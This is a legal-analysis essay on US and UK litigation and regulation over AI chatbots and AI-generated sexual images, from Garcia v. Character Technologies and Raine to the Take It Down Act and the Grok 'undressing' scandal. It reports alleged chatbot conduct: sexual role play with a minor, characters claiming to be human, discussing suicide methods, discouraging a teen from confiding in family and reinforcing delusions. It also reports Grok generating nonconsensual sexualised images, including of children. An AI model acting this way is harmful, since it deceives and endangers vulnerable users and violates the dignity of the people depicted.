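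The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in August 2026. Shortly before it began, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the states' demand at $1.4 trillion. On August 26 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the claims of nearly every state (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction*, 2026). That is little more than 1 per cent of the demand. The settlement also changes the product by setting a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 (ABC7 New York, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The deal needed a court's approval.

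### A boy and a chatbot

Design claims are more useful to people who sue chatbot companies. Section 230 is a weaker obstacle for these plaintiffs because the company's own model wrote the words. But product liability law has traditionally not covered ideas and words, and the First Amendment protects a great deal of harmful speech. Suing over the chatbot's design is a way around those two obstacles as well.

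The leading example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando, Florida. She was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so she assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. The facts below are those allegations, which no jury ever tested.

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities, teachers or therapists. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a chatbot at Google, but Google refused to release it over safety and fairness concerns. They left in 2021 and launched their own chatbot. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over.

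Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, began using the app in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which engaged in romantic and sexual role play with him. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and wrote that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His parents sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few messages with the chatbot and took his own life.

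His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In its motion to dismiss, Character Technologies argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the whole case and that its app was not a product. It did not rely on Section 230.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so companies try hard to keep what they make from being classed as a product. The legal text that Florida follows lists only physical objects as examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have refused to extend strict liability to the ideas in video games, films or the handbooks of *Dungeons & Dragons*, even when parents blamed them for a death.

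Conway relied on a Florida ruling about the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver had claimed that the app distracted the driver, and the judge held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a flaw in the app, not an idea it expressed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app".

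Garcia had made both kinds of complaint. She objected to the sexual conversations and to what characters wrote about suicide, which are matters of content. She also objected that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits, such as stuttering or showing that they were "typing". Conway classed the second group as design choices and wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

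That sentence is too broad. Almost any harmful message depends on some feature of the system that carried it, so a lawyer could redescribe nearly every complaint about content as a complaint about design. The missing age check easily passes the *Lemmon* test because a company can add one without changing what any character writes, but the stuttering does not, because a character stutters by writing words.

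### Duty, defect and cause

A negligence claim also requires a duty of care. Under Florida law, people normally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital may. Garcia conceded that the company had no such custody. Conway found a duty under a broader rule, that whoever creates a foreseeable risk to the public and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risk, partly because Google's own researchers had warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. The researchers' caution counted against the company, much as Prodigy's screening software had counted against Prodigy in 1995.

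Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, which would have been a question for trial. American courts mainly use two tests for this. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second, if a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. Florida's highest court favoured the first test in 2015, and California allows either.

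Garcia would have had a good case under the first test, because few parents would expect sexual role play from an app rated for twelve-year-olds. The second test would have required her lawyers to identify a safer design. If they had proposed an age check, the company could have replied with evidence about error rates and about the adults it would have to turn away or ask for documents. Making the character admit to being a machine would have cost almost nothing.

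The cause of the death would have been harder to prove. Garcia had to show that a flaw in the app contributed to it. An effective age check might have kept Sewell off the app altogether, but he seems unlikely to have used a button for reporting problems, which the app lacked. The company could also have pointed to his diagnosis, and Garcia could have answered that the app had caused the symptoms. At this stage Conway needed only a plausible account of how the app contributed to the death, and Garcia had offered one.

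Conway also allowed a claim that the company had failed to warn parents. The defendants objected that Garcia had not shown she usually read warnings or monitored her son's devices. Conway knew of no rule requiring such proof, and accepted Garcia's statement that she would have stopped him from using the app if she had known the danger.

Google stayed in the case too. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied specialised computing services that the app needed to run. Conway held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component and for aiding the chatbot company's wrongdoing. If other judges agreed, firms that supply models or computing power to a risky chatbot could also be sued, at least where they tailor the service to the customer and know of the danger.

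Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was aimed at Sewell, not his mother.

### Whether the output is protected speech

Character Technologies' most ambitious argument was that its chatbots' words are speech, which would put decades of precedent on its side. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court threw out a suit by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, the company argued in its motion that courts have consistently dismissed such claims at the outset, including claims over a minor's suicide or homicide.

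A chatbot has no constitutional rights, as Conway noted, and it is unclear whether its answers express anything the company wants to say. The company therefore relied on its users' rights, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read or hear something, whoever the speaker is. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that Americans had a right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without first asking the post office for it. That right did not depend on whether the foreign government that printed the propaganda had First Amendment rights.

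Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of young men who could not legally buy beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. She found that it had only likened its chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, both of which the First Amendment covers, without explaining what they have in common. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

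Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett considered a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts qualify. She suggested it might then be doubtful that any human had made an expressive choice. Conway thought a chatbot's output looked more like that tool's decisions than like a company's own rule excluding particular opinions.

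The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, calls Judge Conway's analysis "cursory" on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. If a government could restrict AI output without meeting the First Amendment's tests, it could, for example, forbid chatbots to criticise it. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also concluded that Conway was wrong.

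The critics have the better argument on the narrow question. Barrett was asking whether a platform expresses itself by removing posts, which has little bearing on whether users have a right to read a chatbot's answer. Conway also quoted a precedent that contained the explanation she wanted. In that 2011 case, the Supreme Court protected violent video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and Character.AI offers its users much the same.

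But the company could still be liable if the output counted as speech. In 1975 California's highest court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had argued its broadcasts were protected. The station's contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey, and one of them had forced another driver off the road. A rule that a chatbot must stop after two hours, or must not tell a child that it is human, would probably also be easier to defend than a rule against discussing death. And the right to listen is weakest for the listener in this case, because under *Ginsberg* a 14-year-old has no right to sexual material that is obscene for minors. Only adults could claim a right to receive such role play.

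Conway left open whether AI output is protected speech, but she declined to dismiss the case on that ground before seeing any evidence. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more suits. He thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits might wipe out the AI industry.

### How *Garcia* ended

In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, which could not obtain the terms. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

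No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. The ruling still matters in practice, because even a company that expects to win on appeal may settle rather than let a jury hear from a grieving parent.

### What warnings did for OpenAI

OpenAI won a quite different case, the libel suit *Walters v. OpenAI*, the day before Conway signed her order. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had given ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link, but then generated a summary with an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Riehl, the only person who received the accusation, soon established that it was false and never published it.

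The Georgia judge relied partly on ChatGPT's repeated warnings to Riehl and on OpenAI's work to reduce errors. Walters had not identified any step that a careful company would have taken but OpenAI had not, and the judge refused to find OpenAI negligent just for releasing a system that sometimes makes mistakes. Walters also had not suffered any actual loss.

These points will not help as much in a case like Garcia's. A warning helps in a libel suit because it changes what the words mean to a sensible reader, but in a product case it may not excuse a design that the company could easily have made safer, such as a saw without a guard. Warnings also have to be consistent with the rest of the product, and Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when asked. The evidence of steady improvement is more useful to a defendant, because it bears on whether the company took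 reasonable care.

### *Raine* and the defence of misuse

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of the model he used. Two months later they added a claim that the company had deliberately loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm.

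OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the system had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing the safeguards. It also cited Section 230 as a defence.

The terms of use are a weak defence. Manufacturers normally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager will ignore the terms. The 100 referrals are stronger evidence, but they help both sides. They show that the safeguards partly worked, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. Whether it should have stopped is a design question, so the Raines' lawyers could base much of their case on OpenAI's own figure.

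No court had ruled on whether ChatGPT was defective when OpenAI filed that answer. Many more families have sued since. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), citing the newsletter Platformer, reports that the company faced dozens of private suits by October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

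### Shootings

Some suits blame ChatGPT for injuries to people who never used it. A widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In an earlier motion, the company argued that it could not have known what the FSU gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The widow suing OpenAI replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

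OpenAI has a stronger defense here than in *Raine*. A library is not liable for a crime planned with its books, and a stranger's decision to murder someone usually breaks the chain of causation between a product and an injury. The plaintiffs need evidence that ChatGPT did more than supply facts, or that the conversations plainly showed that violence was coming.

The table lists the defences that companies have pleaded in these cases.

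| Defence | Who raised it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The output is protected speech | Character Technologies in *Garcia* | The judge would not accept it before hearing evidence |
| A chatbot is not a product | Character Technologies in *Garcia*; OpenAI in the Florida State cases | The judge rejected it in *Garcia* for claims about design; OpenAI raised it again in October 2026 |
| The company owed no duty | Character Technologies in *Garcia*; OpenAI in the Florida State cases | The judge found a duty in *Garcia* because the risk was foreseeable |
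| The user was already at risk and broke the rules | OpenAI in *Raine* | Raised in its answer of November 2025 |
| Somebody else committed the crime | OpenAI in the Florida State cases | Raised in its motions of autumn 2026 |
| Warnings and reasonable care | OpenAI in *Walters* | OpenAI won |
| Section 230 | OpenAI in *Raine* | Raised in its answer of November 2025 |

### The states sue OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit has ten counts under consumer-protection law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front*, 2026). Florida also wants the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, a claim governments have used against polluters and opioid manufacturers. OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida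 seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*), but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that later that month Uthmeier asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing new models without guardrails set by a third party. His office had also been looking into possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). Excluding minors would in practice require OpenAI to find out the age of every user in Florida, and it would get some ages wrong. The court order would therefore work much like an age-check law for chatbots.

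On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is far smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence. They also accuse the company of misleading the public about these risks. The states seek penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless the company can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

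OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter limits. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". These are statements to the press, not legal defences, but the remark about perfection fits the argument that worked in *Walters*, that a company must be careful but need not be infallible.

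Consumer-protection suits avoid several of the problems that Garcia faced. A claim that OpenAI lied about safety targets the company's own advertising and public statements, which neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects if they are misleading. The state does not have to prove that ChatGPT is a product, and it can generally seek civil penalties without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. Nearly every state used this approach against Meta, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) presents the new suits as an extension of that campaign from social media to AI. But a state must still show that specific assurances were false, and it is harder to accuse a company of hiding its failure rates if it publishes them.

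### How far the suits concern sexual content

Sexual content reaching a minor was a large part of *Garcia*. Garcia alleged that the chatbot was designed mainly for sexual role play while presenting itself as a friend, a romantic partner or a psychotherapist, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Sexual content is marginal or absent in the other chatbot cases. The Raines' suit is about self-harm, the Florida State cases are about violence, and the eight states' main allegations concern delusions, medical advice, self-harm and attacks.

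One reason is that the worst injuries had other causes. Another is that a claim about sexual content is openly a claim about content, which these plaintiffs are trying to avoid. Lawyers can reach the same material by suing over a missing age check or filter. Congress tried to create duties of this kind in 1996 and 1998, and Texas did so in 2023, but in these lawsuits a jury would decide after the fact whether a reasonable company would have checked users' ages. Legislatures would not have to define what is harmful to minors, but companies could not know in advance what kind of check will be enough.

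Garcia brought one claim that depended directly on a sex-crime statute. Florida makes it an offence to simulate sexual activity live over the internet for a viewer the sender knows, or should know, is under 16. She argued that breaking that law was negligence in itself. The company answered that she had described no simulated sexual activity. Conway found that both sides had offered only unsupported conclusions on the point and let the claim proceed. The case settled before anyone had to decide whether a language model simulates sexual activity by describing a kiss and a moan in text, under a law that legislators wrote with people in mind.

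## Sexual images made by AI: bans and removal duties

Families who sue chatbot companies try to base their claims on design, because claims about content raise First Amendment problems. A ban on sexual images made by AI cannot avoid those problems, since it forbids the content itself. American courts still rely on a 2002 decision about computer graphics, under which much depends on whether the picture shows a real person.

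### Pictures of children who do not exist

In 1996, the year of the Decency Act, Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act. Sexual pictures of real children were already illegal, and the new act extended the ban to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor, even one made entirely on a computer. The Free Speech Coalition, the trade group that later challenged the Texas age-check law, sued, and six Supreme Court justices rejected the extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

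Justice Kennedy's opinion relied on *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Court had let states ban sexual pictures of children, whether or not they were obscene, because making them requires abusing a child. A computer-generated picture, Kennedy wrote, records no crime and creates no victim. Congress also had not limited the 1996 act to obscenity. Kennedy thought the act could reach films with serious artistic value in which teenagers appear to have sex, such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*.

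The government argued that abusers use such pictures to seduce children, and that convincing fakes would make it hard to prove that a real photograph was real. Kennedy replied that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. He also doubted the premise, because few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children if fakes were good enough.

This last argument is weaker now that image generators learn from photographs. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used to train some of these generators. Generating a picture with such a system may harm nobody new, but its training data included images of real victims. Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the result in 2002, was more careful. He noted that no defendant had yet won an acquittal by claiming that his pictures were computer-generated,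 and he thought Congress might have a stronger case if technology changed that.

Congress replied in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. Its main new offence, section 1466A of the criminal code, covers obscene drawings, cartoons and computer images of minors in sexual conduct. The child need not exist, because the Constitution does not protect obscenity. However, prosecutors must prove every part of the *Miller* test, which they need not do for a photograph of a real child. The act also made it a crime to offer or request material as child pornography, even if the material is fake, and the Supreme Court upheld that offence in 2008.

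The obscenity offence has held up well in court against people who distribute or receive such images. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, Arkansas and nearby states, upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures, holding that it does not matter whether the children in them are real. In March, Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to consider whether a hand-drawn cartoon could support such a conviction (Hall and Carpenter, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

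### *United States v. Anderegg*

In 1969 the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing obscene films at home, but in 1990 it refused to extend that protection to sexual pictures of real children. Courts did not have to decide which rule applies to a realistic picture of an invented child until such pictures became easy to make.

The test case is the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The government says he installed Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, on his laptop and added components that let it draw genitals. It says he then typed descriptions of children in sexual positions, adding prompts to exclude adults. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor in a direct message and explained how he made them. Investigators traced the account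 to Anderegg. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and with transferring them to a child under 16.

On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed with the trial judge in *United States v. Anderegg* that the possession charge was unconstitutional. The government had conceded that the pictures could not be linked to any actual child, so *Stanley* protected possession. The arguments for an exception were the ones the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The judges wrote that they had "some concerns" about the lines these precedents draw but were not free to redraw them.

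The decision leaves the other three charges against Anderegg in place, so if the allegations are true he can go to prison for making pictures that he has a right to keep. Almost everyone who has such a picture either made it or received it, and both are crimes, but possession is easier to prove because the prosecutor doesn't have to show where the file came from. Most states have also passed laws against AI-generated abuse images, and the parts that punish possession alone now look vulnerable in the Seventh Circuit's three states.

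The ruling also gives a defendant with realistic pictures a reason to claim that they are all artificial, which is the situation Thomas described in 2002. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one of the Seventh Circuit judges wrote separately to say that courts needed new guidance from the Supreme Court. Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) also calls on the Court to clarify the law. Thomas suggested a compromise, a ban on realistic images with an affirmative defence for people who can show that no child was involved. But the Court has usually distrusted such defences, as its rulings on the Decency Act and COPA show, and someone who downloaded a picture from a stranger could not easily prove where it came from.

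*Anderegg* matters less in practice than it might because its facts are unusual. When the trial judge ruled in 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules that Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* observed that most other federal prosecutions over AI images involved altered pictures of actual children. Congress also banned such pictures in 1996, and the Free Speech Coalition did not challenge that part of the act. Kennedy remarked that they affect the interests of real children, which puts them closer to *Ferber*.

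### The Take It Down Act

Adults in altered pictures had much less protection. A fake nude of a real woman is usually not obscene, and Section 230 let a website leave it online after she complained. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* cites estimates that by 2023 pornography made up 98 per cent of deepfakes online and that 99 per cent of its targets were women. Most states passed laws against sharing such images, but the laws varied and victims often could not find out who had posted the images.

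The first part of the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. The image may be an authentic photograph or a "digital forgery", an image made or altered by software that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed in public what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publication caused harm or was meant to. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

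Congress put this offence in section 223 of the Communications Act, where Exon's indecency ban once stood, so Section 230 does not block prosecution. The test is whether the person in the picture consented, rather than whether the picture is offensive, as it was under Exon's law.

The other part of the act concerns platforms. Websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, have had to offer a way to request removal since May 19, 2026. Email services and internet providers are exempt. A valid request must be in writing and contain

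- a signature, physical or electronic, from the person shown or somebody authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that publication was not consensual
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The duty includes deepfakes, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of government advice to victims.

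The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Victims cannot sue a platform for missing the deadline, but they can report the platform on a dedicated site, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect, Newsroom America reported. A warning letter carries no penalty, so these letters give little indication of how the FTC will treat a site that refuses to comply.

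### False claims

In *Zeran* (1997), the Fourth Circuit refused to adopt this kind of removal duty because it expected services to delete whatever anyone complained about. The Take It Down Act strengthens the incentive to delete, because a platform that leaves an image up risks a federal penalty, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith faces no liability. Moderators have 48 hours to act, and they usually cannot find out in that time whether someone consented to a picture two years ago.

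American copyright law has a similar notice system but gives some protection to the person who posted the material, who can send a counter-notice. The service must then normally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for damages. The Take It Down Act has neither provision. An ex-partner could use it against an adult performer's legitimate work, or a politician against an embarrassing photograph. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he intended to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing intimate images without consent a crime, supported the criminal part of the act but opposed the removal part, partly for fear of false reports.

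There is a good reason not to copy copyright law's counter-notice. It would let an abuser restore the picture by filling in a form, and the victim would have to go to court, probably under her own name, to keep it down. A copyright owner can recover lost sales later, but a victim cannot undo strangers having seen the picture. The lack of any penalty for lying is harder to defend, because Congress could have punished knowingly false requests without delaying honest ones.

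### What Grok did

The act's removal duty was not yet in force when the largest scandal over such images began, and it would not have covered many of them anyway. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found they could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress the person or change their pose. Grok's account then posted the result publicly, often under the original picture. Elon Musk's group of companies includes both X and xAI, which makes Grok.

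Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53 per cent of the images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The scale is not seriously in doubt, but "at least" is too confident. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated the figure from a sample. It counted sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

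The lead plaintiff in a class action against xAI posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on January 2. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. Newsday reports that Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, alleges that Grok's users altered a picture of her at 14 in the same way.

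The Take It Down Act generally does not cover bikini pictures, because the federal definition of an intimate image requires uncovered genitals, a bare female nipple or something comparably explicit. An American woman who finds a humiliating fake of herself in a bikini on X could therefore send a valid notice and still have no right to its removal. British law is broader and also covers images of people in underwear or see-through clothing. Congress drew the line at nudity to keep the law precise, and Grok's users largely stayed within the law.

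X first restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, which critics saw as selling the feature rather than ending it. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users on January 14. X also said it would block users from making such pictures in places where they were illegal. Both companies changed the product within about three weeks, before any regulator had reached a decision, though Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by then.

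### What the regulators have decided

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content applied to X because the Grok account posted its pictures where other users saw them. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app because of a gap in the Act's coverage of private chatbots. It could only consider whether the app needed age checks for pornography.

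In February and March Ofcom ran a behavioural audit, testing X and Grok from accounts its researchers controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), reports that in certain conditions accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography that X was supposed to keep behind one. X fixed this at once, and on October 14 Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children, without making any finding, to concentrate on the part about illegal content, which remains open. Eleven months after the images appeared, the fault Ofcom had publicly identified was unrelated to the reports that prompted the investigation.

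The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and had not decided it by early December. The law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, studied X's three annual risk reports and found that all of them left out Grok, although it was either part of X or a closely related system. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports of internal documents showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If she is right, the Commission has a fairly simple case, since X could hardly have reduced risks it never assessed.

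On February 3, Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, announced a further investigation, into whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok. Data protection law may suit the problem better than the Online Safety Act does, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even if nobody shares the altered version. Prosecutors in France and the attorney general of California also opened inquiries.

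### The private suits

One of several suits against xAI, led by the South Carolina woman and filed on January 23 in northern California, resembles the design claims against chatbot companies. The plaintiffs say that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, and that Grok could not have made the pictures if it had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. This is an easier argument than Megan Garcia would have had against Character.AI, because the plaintiffs can name a safer design that competitors already use. Anderegg allegedly had to add components before his software could draw genitals, which partly supports their argument. His case also shows that a determined user can undo the filtering if he has his own copy of the model, which Grok's users did not have.

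Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) reports that three more plaintiffs filed a proposed class action on March 16 over abuse images made from ordinary photographs of children. Another suit, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training. If a plaintiff proved this, the claim that AI images have no victims would be much weaker.

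The early rulings have dealt with where the cases should be tried. X's terms of use have sent lawsuits to northern Texas since November 2024, KQED reports, and the court in Fort Worth has few judges. A New York judge ordered one woman's suit moved to Texas and refused in July to delay the transfer, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026). In September a California judge declined to pause the women's class action or send it to Texas, Law360 reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. One of the California plaintiffs is not alleged to use X. She says that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and she never agreed to X's terms.

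None of these rulings settles whether Section 230 protects xAI. Its best argument would be that the user supplied whatever was unlawful by choosing the photograph and asking for the bikini. That argument is weaker than it would be for a program that only follows commands, because the user contributed a lawful photograph and a few words, and Grok made the harmful picture. Judge Seeborg reasoned similarly in *Bouck* about advertisements that Meta's tool had written for scammers. X would have much better protection for copies that users saved and reposted. xAI's lawsuits against users fit a strategy of treating the user as the author.

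### Duties on the tool

Age checks burden viewers and removal duties burden hosts. After Grok, several governments have begun to regulate the people who make the images or the companies that make the software. A company that refuses to generate a fake nude protects the person depicted without asking anyone for an identity document. An age check does not protect her, because the harm does not depend on the viewer's age, and a removal duty starts only after she has found the picture.

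| Rule | Who it binds | What triggers it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, crime | Whoever publishes the image | Publication without consent | In force since May 2025 |
| Take It Down Act, removal | Platforms hosting users' posts | A valid request | In force since May 2026 |
| British creation offence | Whoever makes or requests the image | Making it or asking for it | In force since February 2026 |
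| Minnesota nudification law | Website operators and software developers | Letting users make the image | On hold during xAI's lawsuit |
| EU nudification ban | Suppliers and users of AI systems | Offering or using a system for the banned purpose | In force since December 2, 2026 |

In Britain it was already illegal to share an intimate image without consent, whether real or fake. On February 6, 2026, it also became a crime to create one or ask for one, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Britain's ban on possessing sexual images of children covers artificial images, so Anderegg would have had no defence there. The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act also contained an offence of making, possessing or supplying software adapted to generate child abuse images. In January ministers said they would use the same bill against tools that digitally undress adults. In September Ofcom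 (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes.

Minnesota's law is the American test of regulating the tools that make these images. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not shown in the original, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the penalty as $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. As with the Texas age-check law, the attorney general enforces the ban, so the company had an official to sue.

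Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed and had not shown irreparable harm. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department had taken xAI's side. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while the case continues.

xAI argues that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much of it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees, although he thinks people who use nudification apps deserve to be shunned. The objection has some force. Minnesota's own supreme court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images in 2020, under strict scrutiny, but that law punished people who knew or should have known that the person in the picture had not consented. A rule for software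 applies earlier, when nobody may know whether the person in the photograph is the user herself or whether the picture will ever leave her phone. Legislators could answer this by exempting images made with verified consent, though the company would then need some way of checking who is in the photograph, with the same problems of error and stored data as an age check.

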